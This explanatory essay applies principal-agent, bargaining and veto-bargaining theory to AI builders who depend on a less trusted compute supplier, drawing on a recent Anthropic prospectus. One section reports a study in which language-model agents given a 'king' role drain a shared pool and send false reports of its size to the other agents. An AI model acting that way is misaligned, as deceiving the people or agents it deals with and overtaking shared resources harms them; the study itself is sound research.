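# How a trusted group and a less trusted resource holder can cooperate on an AI project

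## The two groups, the resource and the basic ideas

An AI project may depend on two separate groups. The *builders* have the skill and attempt the hard task. The *resource holder*, or *holder* for short, controls something the task requires, such as computer chips, money, access to a trained model or legal permission. A problem arises when the people judging the project trust the builders more than the holder, because the project then depends on promises that those people doubt.

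The situation takes at least four forms. An AI developer rents computing power ("compute") from a supplier that owns the data centres. A safety team inside an AI company needs the leadership's agreement to run its experiments or delay a release. Outside evaluators, who test models for dangerous behaviour, can test only what the laboratory gives them access to. A company may need licences or export permits that only a government can grant.

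### An invented example

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the project is worth 100 (in whatever unit) if the builders have the holder's compute. Without it, they can still run a smaller project worth 20 to them. The holder can earn 30 by renting the same compute to other customers.

The 20 and the 30 are the *outside options*, what each group gets if they make no deal. The *surplus* is the value of the joint project minus the sum of the outside options, here 100 − (20 + 30) = 50. If the project were worth only 45, the surplus would be −5 and the groups would do better without a deal, even if they got on well.

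Each group must also do at least as well with the deal as without it, a requirement called its *participation constraint*. Let P be the total that the builders pay the holder. The holder needs P ≥ 30 and the builders need 100 − P ≥ 20, so any P from 30 to 80 satisfies both constraints. The two groups settle on a value in that range by bargaining.

In practice, a builder often faces several resource holders at once, such as a chip supplier and a government. The survey *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026) gives a result by Karavaev for a related case, in which several principals jointly pay one agent. The principals can sustain a joint outcome exactly when two conditions hold. Each principal's income from the outcome must be at least the most profit it could make by dealing with the agent alone, and the principals' total profit must be at least the sum of those stand-alone profits.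 The second condition is the surplus test applied to more parties. In a simpler model that the survey also covers, cooperation fails when the principals' interests are nearly opposite, and one principal ends up paying the agent alone and paying too much.

### Who is the principal and who is the agent

Economists study such arrangements with principal-agent theory. In an early statement of the theory, *The Economic Theory of Agency*, Ross (1973) wrote that an agency relationship arises when one party, the agent, acts on behalf of another, the principal, in some domain of decisions. He thought such relationships were everywhere, from employer and employee to the state and the governed.

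Under this definition, each group is both principal and agent. The holder is a principal because it puts its compute into work that it cannot do itself and relies on the builders to do it well. So are the builders, who give up their smaller project and rely on the holder to deliver the compute on time and in full. Ross worked out only the principal's problem, though he mentioned in passing that one could pose a comparable "agent's problem".

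The model in *Robust contracting under double moral hazard* (Carroll and Bolte, 2023) most closely matches the situation of the builders and the holder. A principal decides whether to supply a costly input, without which there is no output. If she supplies it, the agent chooses how to work and produces a partly random output. The contract can refer to the output but not to the input or the work. Carroll and Bolte note that both sides make costly contributions and that the labels "principal" and "agent" only mark their different roles. Their leading application is franchising, where the brand's owner has to keep advertising and the local manager has to run the shop properly.

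*Moral hazard* is the problem that one party cannot fully observe what the other does after the deal is made. According to the Nobel Prize's popular account of contract theory (2016), it arises when the parties' interests conflict and they also cannot measure conduct perfectly. If the builders could see and prove where every chip was working, the contract could simply require delivery. In Carroll and Bolte's model, the moral hazard is "double" because neither party can fully observe what the other does.

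The invented example shows why a fair price is not enough. Suppose the builders pay a flat 50 in advance and cannot prove in court what the holder delivered. If the holder delivers, it gets 50 instead of 30 and the builders get 50 instead of 20, so both participation constraints hold. But the holder can keep the 50, rent the compute elsewhere for another 30, and finish with 80. The deal therefore violates the *incentive constraint*, the condition that keeping a promise leaves a party at least as well off as breaking it.

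Now let the holder also receive a share *s* of the finished project. It keeps its promise if 100*s* ≥ 30, so it needs at least 30 per cent. The flat fee doesn't affect this condition, because the holder gets it either way. Similarly, what the builders keep has to be enough to justify the effort of doing the work well. In the simplest version of their model, Carroll and Bolte find that the best contract gives the worker as large a share as possible while leaving the supplier enough reason to supply. A fixed fee then determines how much each side ends up with. A real supplier can deliver half the input or deliver it late, and Carroll and Bolte concede that an all-or-nothing input is a strong assumption.

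Incentive constraints also apply to telling the truth. *Private information* is something that one group knows and the other cannot observe, such as what the compute would earn elsewhere. If the holder claims 60 instead of 30 and the builders believe it, they will pay at least 60 and still end up with more than their outside option of 20. If the holder claims 85, the builders will walk away, and the two groups will lose a joint surplus of 50. The builders can exaggerate their outside option in the same way. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, calls the problem of getting people to share information honestly "adverse selection" and uses "moral hazard" for hidden actions.

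### Trusted by whom

The same constraints would hold, with different numbers, if the builders were the less trustworthy side.

*Trust* here means a particular observer's estimate that a group will do what it promised when nobody is watching. *The Topology of Communities of Trust*, following the philosopher Annette Baier, treats trust as a relation between a trustor, a trustee and a "field". For example, a ministry might trust a laboratory to keep its models secure but not to report its own failed tests. So "the trusted group" is short for "the group that certain observers trust on certain matters". The holder's shareholders may judge differently. The holder may well think, perhaps rightly, that it is the responsible party, with legal duties and a reputation to lose, and that the builders are enthusiasts with somebody else's money.

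A group can trust a resource holder less without distrusting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Trust* cite Karen Jones's point that trust and distrust are contraries with a neutral space between them. A new supplier with no record belongs in that space, unlike one that has already broken a contract.

Economists usually treat trust as an estimate too. Furlong describes their notion as one in which people form subjective probabilities about what others will do. This notion is thin, but it fits the example. Suppose the groups agree to split the finished project 50–50, with no payment in advance. The builders give up 20 and get 50 if the holder supplies the compute, so joining makes sense if they think the chance of that is at least 20/50, or 40 per cent. The holder gives up 30 and gets 50 if the builders succeed, so it needs the chance of that to be at least 30/50, or 60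 per cent. Each calculation assumes that the group making it will itself behave well, and ignores any dislike of risk. Although the observers trust the holder less, the holder has to trust its partner more than the builders do, because it gives up more.

### Aims and competence

Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000), in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability*, object that expressing trust as a bare number hides the reasons for it. They argue that trusting someone requires a theory of that party's mind, including its beliefs and goals. For example, a 60 per cent chance that the compute arrives could mean that the holder is willing but runs its data centres badly, or that it runs them well but is thinking of selling to a rival. Extra engineers would help only with the first problem.

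Other authors divide trustworthiness more finely. Banu, in *Whom Do We Trust?*, lists competence, predictability and responsiveness. For the builders and the holder, the most useful distinction is between aims and competence, which *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) makes precise. In a delegation game, several principals each hand a task to one agent, and the agents must deal with each other. In the paper's example, two self-driving cars choose between a motorway and a seafront road. A car scores 6 for the motorway and 2 for the seafront, less a penalty of 3 or 2 respectively if both cars take the same road. It is a failure of control if a car takes a road its passenger dislikes, and a failure of cooperation if both cars take the motorway and jam it. Either failure can come from a lack of *alignment* (the preferences differ) or a lack of *capability*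 (someone is bad at pursuing them).

For the control side the definitions run as follows:

- *Individual alignment.* Rescale the principal's and the agent's utility functions so that they are comparable, measure the distance *d* between them, and take 1 − *d*/2. The result is 1 if the preferences are identical and 0 if they are opposite.
- *Individual capability.* Given what the others do, find the agent's worst and best available results by its *own* lights, and see how far from worst to best it gets. An agent that gets nine-tenths of the way scores 0.9.

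Two further measures, collective alignment and collective capability, describe how similar the agents' preferences are to one another and how well the agents work together. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the four measures vary independently, meaning that with any three held fixed, some game exists in which the fourth takes any given value. Agents' aims therefore can't be inferred from their competence. *ALIGN* (2026), a paper on having several language models answer a question for one principal, also treats the two separately, assuming similar capacity and non-negative alignment as distinct conditions. Without the alignment condition, the models would submit answers that undermine the principal's objective, and greater skill would make this worse.

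With an observer as the principal and a group as the agent, the definitions also show which part of trust depends on the observer. Alignment does, because it compares the group with one particular observer. If two observers have opposed preferences, a holder that shares the first observer's preferences exactly gets an alignment score of 1 from the first and 0 from the second. Capability refers only to the group's own goals, so the two observers could agree on it. People who disagree about whether a holder is "trustworthy" may therefore be disagreeing about whose aims count.

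Good control does not guarantee cooperation, because two groups can each serve their own side faithfully and still ruin a joint project. Sourbut and colleagues construct a game in which both agents are perfectly capable and perfectly aligned with their principals, yet the only equilibrium (a state in which neither agent gains by changing its own choice alone) loses nearly all the value at stake.

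They also ran simulations in which they held three measures at 0.9 and varied the fourth, generating 25 random games with about ten outcomes each at every step. The principals' welfare rose as each measure increased. Alignment mattered more than capability, which they attributed to coordination being easy in small games. They then tried to infer the measures from samples of play in another 100 random games, with up to 10,000 outcomes, and found alignment far easier to infer than capability.

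That result probably does not carry over to builders assessing a holder, though it would help them if it did. The samples included the payoffs of both agents and principals, and the builders cannot see the holder's payoffs. The model is also limited because each principal has one agent and the principals themselves cannot act. It provides good terms for describing the builders and the holder, but is not much help in predicting what they will do.

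### Designing the reward and designing the rules

Principal-agent theory takes the relationship as given and designs the reward. In Ross's version the project's payoff *w* depends on the agent's act *a* and on luck *θ*. The principal chooses a fee schedule *f*, which sets the agent's pay for each payoff. With *U* and *G* as the utilities of principal and agent, the problem is

$$\max_f \; E\,U[w(a,\theta)-f(w(a,\theta))]$$

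subject to two conditions. The act *a* must be the one that maximises the agent's own expected utility, $E\,G[f(w(a,\theta))]$, which is the incentive constraint. And that expected utility must be at least some minimum *k*, which is the participation constraint. Ross observes that the fee schedule is really the outcome of a bargain, and then sets the bargaining aside. In general, he finds, the principal's best schedule is not efficient: another schedule could make one party better off without hurting the other, if only the principal could monitor the agent's act. For a fairly broad class of payoffs, however, the need to motivate the agent costs nothing.

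Mechanism design starts a step earlier, with the choice of the rules themselves. A *mechanism* is a set of rules that turns what the parties report or do into decisions and payments. Myerson points out that changing the mechanism changes the game people play. In the invented example, a principal-agent theorist asks what share of the 100 will keep the holder supplying compute. A mechanism designer can ask whether the two should negotiate directly at all. Both could instead report their outside options to an auditor, who would use a published formula to decide whether the project goes ahead and at what price, or rival suppliers could bid.

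Constraints remain even with the wider choice. *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's economics prize, describes a result that Leonid Hurwicz, the field's founder, proved in 1972. In a standard exchange economy, no mechanism can at once make honesty everyone's best choice whatever the others do, leave nobody worse off for taking part, and produce an efficient outcome.

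Someone also has to administer the rules. Myerson begins his analysis with a trustworthy central mediator, to whom each person reports in confidence. He uses the mediator only to work out what any institution could achieve, but builders and a holder who want to use such a scheme need a real one. If the builders take that role themselves, the holder has much the same reason to doubt them as they have to doubt the holder.

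## Working out what each group can do without the other

In the invented example, any payment from 30 to 80 leaves both groups better off than no deal. Where the payment falls within that range depends on *leverage*, the power to get better terms by being able to manage without the other side. To estimate leverage, a group needs to know the value of its own outside option and its partner's.

### Dividing the surplus

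The mathematician John Nash proposed the standard formula in 1950. Let the builders end up with *x* and the holder with *y*, where *x* + *y* = 100. The *Nash bargaining solution* is the division that makes the product of the two groups' gains over their outside options as large as possible:

$$\max_{x+y=100}\;(x-20)(y-30)$$

The two gains add up to the surplus of 50. If the builders gain *g*, the holder gains 50 − *g*, and the product *g*(50 − *g*) is largest when *g* = 25. The builders therefore finish with 20 + 25 = 45 and the holder with 30 + 25 = 55. The holder finishes with 10 more only because it could earn 10 more elsewhere.

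Nash derived the product from four conditions. The division must waste nothing. It must treat the groups alike if their positions are alike. It must not change if one group's utility is rescaled, or if options the groups would not have chosen are removed. The equal-treatment condition is the most doubtful here, because builders who will run out of money in three months bargain badly against a supplier that can wait. Economists allow for this by giving the builders a share *w* of the surplus, so they finish with 20 + 50*w*. With *w* = 0.3 they would get 35.

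Under the equal split, a group that improves its fallback gains half of the improvement. If the builders raise the value of their smaller project from 20 to 40, the surplus falls to 30 and they get 40 + 15 = 55, which is 10 more than before. They should therefore be willing to spend up to 10 on the improvement, even if they never expect to use the fallback.

The split also depends on what each group earns during the talks. A holder that rents out its chips by the week keeps collecting its outside income until the two sides agree. But suppose each group earns nothing during the talks and can take its outside option only by leaving for good. In the usual model of alternating offers, two equally patient groups then split the whole 100 evenly. The holder's threat to leave for 30 isn't credible, because leaving would mean giving up 50. So it matters to the builders whether the holder's chips are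 rented out or idle during the negotiation.

### A second supplier

If there is also a second supplier, identical to the first, with enough compute for the whole project, the two can undercut each other. If the first asks for 55, the second can ask for 54 and still do far better than its outside income of 30. The first can then ask for 53, and so on down to 30, where neither gains by undercutting further and the builders keep 70.

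The Nash formula gives the same result. The builders' outside option is now a deal with the other supplier, worth 70 to them, instead of the smaller project. The surplus from dealing with the first supplier is therefore 100 − (70 + 30) = 0. Competition can also favour the holder. If two equally skilled teams of builders competed for a single holder, the teams would bid the payment up to 80, leaving the winner with the 20 it could get without the holder.

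The second supplier helps the builders only to the extent that they could switch to it. If moving the work would cost them 10, the first supplier can charge up to 40. If the second supplier has a better use for its chips and won't accept less than 45, the first can charge up to 45. If the two suppliers agree not to undercut each other, the builders are no better off than they were with one supplier.

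### Power without ownership

The holder in the example has leverage because it owns the chips. Rajan and Zingales, in *The Influence of the Financial Revolution on the Nature of Firms*, credit Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart with a well-known economic account of why ownership matters. Contracts cannot cover every situation, so the parties must bargain over whatever the contract leaves out. The owner of a unique asset that production requires has power in that bargaining because it controls the asset.

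Rajan and Zingales ask where power comes from when a firm has no such asset. Their example is the advertising agency Saatchi and Saatchi. Institutional investors who disliked the agency's direction tried to cut the pay of its chairman, Maurice Saatchi. He left, and many key executives and some important clients went with him. The shareholders still owned the company but had lost a sizeable part of its business.

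They conclude that power comes from control of a *critical resource*, meaning anything scarce that production depends on, including ideas and skills. This control grows as other people specialise around the resource. Saatchi's colleagues and clients had grown used to working with him and would have been much less productive without him, so his talent gave him some control over theirs. An owner can transfer a machine by selling it, but control that comes from other people's specialisation takes time to build, through the way a firm organises its work and rewards its people.

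This adds two points to the ownership account. The builders can have power even if they own no equipment, because the project is worth 100 only with their skill and they can leave together. Bargaining power can also shift without any change in ownership. If the builders write all their software for one supplier's chips, the value of their smaller project might drop from 20 to 10. The surplus would then rise to 60, and the builders would get 40 and the holder 60. Specialising in this way also exposes the builders to *hold-up*, where the other side demands better terms once they cannot take the investment back. A holder that builds a data centre to the builders' unusual design weakens its position in the same way.

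An earlier paper by the same two economists, *Power in a Theory of the Firm* (1998), makes the stronger claim that regulating access to a critical resource can work better than giving people ownership. Power from access depends more on making the right investment than power from ownership does, and ownership can discourage people from specialising. For example, builders with time on a holder's cluster have good reason to learn to use it well. If they owned the chips, they could profit by selling them instead. The drawback for the builders is that a holder can withdraw access much more easily than it can take back chips it has sold.

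### Why compute gives its owner leverage

In 2001, Rajan and Zingales thought easier finance was making plant and equipment less critical. A group of managers could leave, raise money and buy the same machines. Buying the most advanced AI chips this way is much harder, because their supply responds slowly to demand.

Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, compare compute with the other main technical inputs to AI. People can copy data, algorithms and trained models easily, and one person's use does not stop another's. Compute is different in four respects:

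- *Detectable.* Large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that uses a lot of power.
- *Excludable.* Chips are physical objects, so their owner can keep others from using them.
- *Quantifiable.* People can measure, report and verify amounts of computing power.
- *Supplied by few firms.* A small number of companies dominate chip design, fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires.

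Sastry and colleagues wrote mainly about what policymakers could do with compute, but the same features matter in a private bargain. The holder can credibly threaten to withhold compute because it can exclude the builders from using it. Supply is concentrated, so a second supplier is hard to find, which keeps the payment well above 30. Compute is also quantifiable, so the two sides can write a contract for a stated amount, which should help the builders too. The earlier example assumed that the builders could not prove what the holder delivered, but this is less realistic for the number of chips than for something like whether the holder gave their jobs proper priority.

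The leverage can also shrink. Sastry and colleagues list progress in algorithms and hardware among the limits on governing AI through compute, and note that some specialised systems have performed impressively with far less compute. In the example, if the builders learn to do more with fewer chips, the value of their smaller project rises above 20.

### Anthropic and its cloud suppliers

In October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a prospectus, the document a company must issue before selling shares to the public. The prospectus shows in unusual detail how much a builder depends on compute. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*. That is more than half of its $16.3 billion revenue for the period.

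Much of Anthropic's computing power comes from the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which it describes as "investors, customers, distribution partners and competitors". Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* reports that sales through their cloud platforms produced 48 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026, up from 11 per cent in 2023. It also lists the minimum payments Anthropic has promised each company, which it owes even if it doesn't use the capacity: $114.5 billion to Google by the end of 2033, $110 billion to Amazon by the end of 2036, and $44.9 billion to Microsoft.

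All three companies also have their own AI models. Anthropic warns that they might favour those models in pricing, placement or access to computing capacity, NDTV Profit reports. In the example's terms, a supplier with its own models has another profitable use for its chips, so its outside option is higher than 30. It might also gain if its customer's product fell behind, which the example leaves out. However, Anthropic was listing risks for investors, and companies have legal reasons to make such lists long, so the warning is not evidence that any supplier has favoured its own models.

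Anthropic has several competing suppliers, which protects it on paper. In Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, an analyst at the investment research firm thinks that Anthropic has more room for error than a smaller laboratory because it has spread its compute across Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others. He adds that contracted capacity is not the same as capacity that already has power and permits and is online. A builder that wants to switch suppliers next month can use only the second kind.

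The minimum commitments weaken the protection further. Moving work from one supplier to another saves Anthropic little until it has used up what it must pay for anyway. Its own customers, however, can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*. The suppliers also share a bottleneck in chip manufacturing. Anthropic names its reliance on advanced chips made in Taiwan, particularly by TSMC, as a significant vulnerability, and competition between cloud companies would not help much if the supply of those chips stopped.

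However, the dependence is mutual. The cloud companies keep a fee on each sale of Claude, and the fees Anthropic pays to such partners rose by $2.7 billion in a year. Amazon also owns roughly 9 per cent of Anthropic, so it would bear part of any loss it inflicted on the company.

Forlini (2026) reports in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* that Anthropic also plans to set up its own data centres. In the example, this amounts to paying for a better fallback. Anthropic would depend less on renting data centres from its competitors, but it would still need another company's chips.

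### What unequal control does to the total

The bargaining formula divides a fixed total of 100. But the total may depend on who has power over whom, because people tend to contribute less when they expect to lose what they put in. Cox, Ostrom and Walker (2011) tested this in *Bosses and Kings* with 280 undergraduates in 70 anonymous groups of four, and each group played once.

In half of the games, the group started with a common pool of $120. Each player could take up to $30 from it, in steps of $3. Every $3 taken added only $1 to the taker's private earnings, and the four players shared whatever remained in the pool equally. With $z_i$ as the amount that player *i* takes, the payoff was

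$$\frac{z_i}{3}+\frac{1}{4}\Big(120-\sum_{j=1}^{4} z_j\Big)$$

A player who takes $3 therefore gets $1 but loses 75 cents from their share of the remainder, for a net gain of 25 cents. The other three players lose 75 cents each. The group earns $120 if nobody takes anything and $40 if everyone takes the full $30.

Cox and colleagues compared three versions of a four-player game. In the symmetric game, all four players chose at once. In the boss game, one player chose last, after seeing what the others had done, but had the same $30 limit as they did. In the king game, the last player did not have that limit and could take everything that was left.

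Groups with a king earned significantly less than symmetric groups. Groups with a boss did not earn significantly less (p = 0.71), but with only eight boss groups and nine symmetric ones, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Groups with a king earned less because the ordinary players left significantly less in the pool than players in the symmetric game did, and the kings then took much of what remained. Cox and colleagues report that kings took $18.16 on average. Their definition of the measure implies that this is on top of an ordinary player's $30, which would bring the total to about $48 out of roughly $70.

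In the other half of the games, each player started with $10 of private money and could contribute to a fund that tripled it. The possible payoffs were the same as in the pool games. The kings took $0.63 on average, even though the ordinary players had left them about as much as in the pool games. Cox and colleagues attribute the difference to reciprocity, since contributing one's own money looks more generous than taking less than one could from a common pool. The groups with kings still earned significantly less than symmetric groups, partly because the ordinary players contributed less. A joint AI project resembles the contribution games more than the pool games, since the builders contribute something of their own. The result suggests that a holder may show more restraint than the pool games imply, but that the builders may still contribute less.

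These people played only once, so they had no later rounds to consider. Cox, Sadiraj and Walker (2024) studied repeated play in *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games*. They gave the powerful player better information as well as more options, and again found signs of harm.

### The same games with language models

*Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) turned the pool games into a simulation called SovSim, in which four copies of a language model play for up to 12 rounds. The payoff formula is the same, but whatever remains in the pool after each round now doubles, up to $120. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses permanently. Starting from a full pool, the four agents can take a total of $60 every round and the pool will still refill.

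Borah added a fourth game, in which the king also announces the size of the pool. The other agents see only the announcement, which may be false. He ran each game five times per model and counted the share of runs in which the pool lasted all 12 rounds. The results for the six models in his main comparison were:

| Model | Symmetric | Boss | King | Misreporting king |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% | 100% | 60% |
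| GPT-5 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| o3 | 100% | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| o4-mini | 40% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Borah tested eleven models. Their survival rate fell on average by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a misreporting king, compared with the symmetric game.

Gemini-3.1-Flash matched GPT-4o by surviving every run of the king game, and DeepSeek-V3.2 matched GPT-4o's 60 per cent survival rate when the king misreported. However, GPT-4o's king took little in the early rounds but a large share in the last one, when there were no later rounds to lose.

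The collapses hurt the kings too. If nobody takes anything, each agent earns $30 a round, or $360 over the whole game, whereas a king who seizes a full pool at once gets $40. Bad arithmetic doesn't seem to have caused the collapses. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini chose a sustainable amount every time, yet when a copy of it was king, the pool collapsed in the first round of every run. o4-mini caught every false announcement in another test but never survived the misreporting game. When Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral labels for two of the models, their behaviour barely changed.

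The king's announcements were false in 108 of 115 rounds. Five of the six models mostly understated the pool so that the others would take less and leave more for the king. Borah attributes most of the damage to the king's unlimited right to take, but says the false reports made it worse. As a boss, GPT-5 took more than its sustainable share in every round, but it could never take more than $30, and the pool always survived. As a king, with no limit, it collapsed the pool in all five runs. The human groups also suffered much more from kings than from bosses. Builders who can't avoid depending on one holder may therefore benefit a lot from a firm cap on what it can take.

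The simulation is weak evidence about particular models. With five runs per game, one run changes a survival rate by 20 percentage points. By late 2026, developers had also released newer models than most of those in the table. The agents could not talk to each other, punish anyone or form coalitions, and all four were usually copies of the same model.

Applying either study to builders and a holder takes some care, because their situation differs in two ways. In the pool games, cooperating means leaving a common stock alone, and the group would do better without a king. A compute supplier contributes something the project needs, so removing it would reduce the total from 100 to 50. The ordinary players also could not leave the game once it began. Builders with a usable second supplier can leave a holder that takes too much, and a holder that knows this has a reason for restraint that the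 kings did not have.

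## Deciding how far to depart from the technically best design

So far the two groups have bargained over money, and their agreements haven't changed the project itself. In practice the holder often wants a say in the design too. A cloud company may want the system to run only on its own chips, and a government may want the power to switch it off. The builders then have to choose between the *technically best design*, the one they would pick if they needed nobody else's consent, and a worse one that the holder is more likely to accept.

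The builders should sometimes accept a technically worse design to keep the holder's cooperation, because a design that the holder refuses helps nobody. They should not accept every compromise, though, since some designs do more harm than building nothing. How far they should go depends largely on what would happen if the holder refused.

### Three designs

In another invented example, the builders have three designs but can make only one offer, which the holder will accept or reject. Design A is the technically best, B is a compromise, and C gives the holder nearly everything it asked for.

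| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of working, once built | 90% | 75% | 50% |
| Chance that the holder consents | 40% | 80% | 95% |
| Chance of delivery (the product of the two) | 36% | 60% | 47.5% |
| Chance of disaster, once built | 1% | 3% | 10% |

B is the best design if delivery is the only consideration, because moving from A to B doubles the chance of consent and reduces performance by a sixth, while moving from B to C reduces performance by a third for only a small gain in consent.

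Now count the disasters. Let *D* be the cost of a disaster, measured in multiples of what success is worth. If a refusal means that nobody builds anything, the expected values are

$$A:\;0.36-0.004D \qquad\qquad B:\;0.60-0.024D$$

where 0.004 is 0.4 × 1% and 0.024 is 0.8 × 3%. A is better once 0.02*D* exceeds 0.24, so once a disaster costs more than 12 times what success is worth. For software that schedules hospital appointments it probably wouldn't. For a system that might help somebody make a weapon, the multiple could run into the thousands, and the builders should then hold out for A even though the holder will probably refuse it.

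### What happens after a refusal

That conclusion relies on a refusal being safe. Suppose instead that a holder who turns the builders down hires less careful people and builds alone, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster. The total risk is then

$$A:\;0.4\times1\%+0.6\times10\%=6.4\% \qquad\qquad B:\;0.8\times3\%+0.2\times10\%=4.4\%$$

B is now both safer and more likely to deliver, so it wins whatever a disaster costs. (This gives no value to the holder's own success. If the builders valued that as much as their own, and thought it more than 60 per cent likely, A would come out ahead on benefits again.)

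The designs and the builders' values are the same in both cases, and only the forecast about the holder has changed. If the chance that a refused holder builds alone is *h*, B is the safer offer when *h* is above one half. Below that, A is the better offer only if a disaster is more than 12/(1 − 2*h*) times as bad as success is good, which for *h* = 25 per cent means 24 times. Two people who care equally about safety can therefore disagree about compromising because one thinks the holder would build alone if refused.

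The holder has a reason to make the builders believe *h* is high, so it makes sense for the builders to estimate *h* from whether the holder has the staff and money to build alone, and to give little weight to the holder's announcements.

The calculation also assumes a single offer. Suppose that every holder who would accept A would also accept B. If the builders could offer A and then, if refused, B, the chance of delivery would be 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.75 = 66 per cent, which is better than offering B alone. But a holder who prefers B and expects it to be offered next will refuse A. The result therefore depends on who can make proposals and on whether the other side believes that an offer is final.

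### Proposals and vetoes

Political scientists call this situation *veto bargaining*, in which one side drafts a proposal and the other can only accept it or reject it and keep the status quo. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) gives the standard analysis. Its typical case is a school superintendent who wants the largest possible budget but needs voters to approve it in a referendum. Voters can't amend the budget, and if they reject it, spending is set at a fallback level prescribed by law.

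In a simple model, the possible designs lie on a line from 0, the status quo, to 1, the builders' favourite. The holder's favourite is at *v*, and the holder prefers designs closer to *v*. It will accept any design at least as close to *v* as the status quo is, which means anything up to 2*v*. If *v* = 0.3, the builders propose 0.6, which the holder is just willing to accept. If *v* is 0.5 or more, the builders can propose 1 and the holder will accept it.

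If the status quo improves from 0 to 0.2, it is only 0.1 away from the holder's favourite, so the holder will accept nothing beyond 0.4. Romer and Rosenthal prove more generally that when the fallback is below the typical voter's preferred level of spending, lowering it never leads to a smaller approved budget and usually leads to a larger one. They conclude that a large majority of voters may be better off if the superintendent can raise some tax without asking them, because this removes the threat of having no schools at all.

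Oregon later tried something close to this. Before 1987, a school district that lost its budget vote often fell back to little or no local funding. From 1987 to 1990, such a district was guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in dollars. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal compared the two periods in *The twilight of the setter* and found that the guarantee sharply limited districts' ability to win approval for large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback.

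Being the ones to propose the design helps the builders a lot when the holder badly wants the project and has no other way to get it, but much less when the holder can live with the status quo. The cloud supplier in the last section, which could charge more because it had income from other customers, is also well placed to resist a design it dislikes.

The proposer does better still if it can keep proposing to a group that votes. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a proposer that makes a series of proposals, adapting each one to the policy the last vote left in place. Under a condition on preferences that holds in many rich sets of policies, the proposer gets its favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. Builders who answer to a committee of funders might have some of that power. They seem unlikely to have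 it over a single holder, because nobody can outvote a lone veto player.

### Offering a range

In the calculation above, the builders knew *v*. Usually they don't, and they may propose 0.6 to a holder whose favourite is really at 0.2. The holder then vetoes the proposal, although both sides would have preferred 0.3 to nothing. In *Delegation in Veto Bargaining*, Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden (2020) look for the best result that any set of rules could give a proposer with this uncertainty when no money changes hands. In the cases they concentrate on, the best method is to offer a menu and let the veto player choose from it or refuse everything.

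In a simple case, the holder's favourite design is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the builders' favourite is at 1. The builders' loss is the square of the distance between the result and 1, so a shortfall twice as large causes four times the loss.

- If they offer only 1, the holder refuses half the time and the average loss is 0.50.
- The best single compromise is 2/3. The holder refuses it a third of the time, and the average loss is 0.41.
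- If they let the holder choose anything from 0 to 1, it never refuses, and the average loss falls to 0.33.

The builders do best here by giving up most of their power over the proposal. Kartik and colleagues call this *full delegation* and prove that it is optimal when fewer holders have favourites close to the builders' own than far from it, or when the builders are sufficiently averse to risk. The opposite policy, offering only 1, can be best when the builders care only about the average result and most holders are likely to want something close to 1. Menus that run from some minimum *c* up to 1 fall between these two policies.

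Builders who are willing to accept 0.6 should offer every option from 0.6 to 1. Some holders would choose 0.8 if asked, and builders who offer only 0.6 won't find that out.

Real designs can't all be placed along a single line, though, and a holder offered A and B will choose the one it prefers, even if the builders hoped for the other. Offering a menu helps only when different kinds of holder want different things. The model also excludes payments, so the proposer can compromise only on the design itself.

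### Should a less trusted holder get less choice?

Most people would leave more decisions to a partner they trust than to one they distrust. In delegation theory this is the *ally principle*. Gersen and Vermeule (2012), in *Delegating to Enemies*, define it roughly as the claim that, all else equal, a principal will rationally delegate more authority to agents who share its preferences. They describe it as an axiom of institutional design but argue that it fails in many real cases.

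The usual argument for the principle assumes that the agent knows more than whoever delegates to it. A legislature lets an agency set safety standards because the agency knows more about safety, and restricts the agency because it may want different standards. The closer the agency's aims are to the legislature's, the less reason there is to restrict it. The same reasoning applies to some of the builders' decisions. For example, the holder knows its own data centres, so if it shares the builders' aims, they should let it decide how to lay out the cluster.

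The opposite holds when the builders give the holder a choice in order to avoid a veto. Kartik and colleagues find that a veto player who is more likely to agree should get *less* discretion. A holder whose favourite certainly lies above 0.5 will accept 1, so the builders have no reason to offer it anything else. They need to offer a range only to a holder whose agreement is in doubt. A later paper, *The optimality of (stochastic) veto delegation* (2022), finds that in a related model greater agreement does not consistently shrink or widen the range.

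The builders should ask why they are giving the holder a choice. A less trusted holder may deserve more say than an ally over matters where the builders need only its consent. It may deserve less say than an ally where they would rely on its judgement, since that requires both kinds of trust described in the first section, trust in its aims and trust in its competence.

The principle can fail even when consent is not at issue. Jo (2010), in *The Ally Principle and Bureaucratic Structure*, reports that earlier models support it when the possible agents are fully informed and differ only in their aims, but that it fails when some are more capable than others or when they lack information. A skilled resource holder with somewhat different aims can therefore be a better partner than a less skilled one whose aims are closer to the group's.

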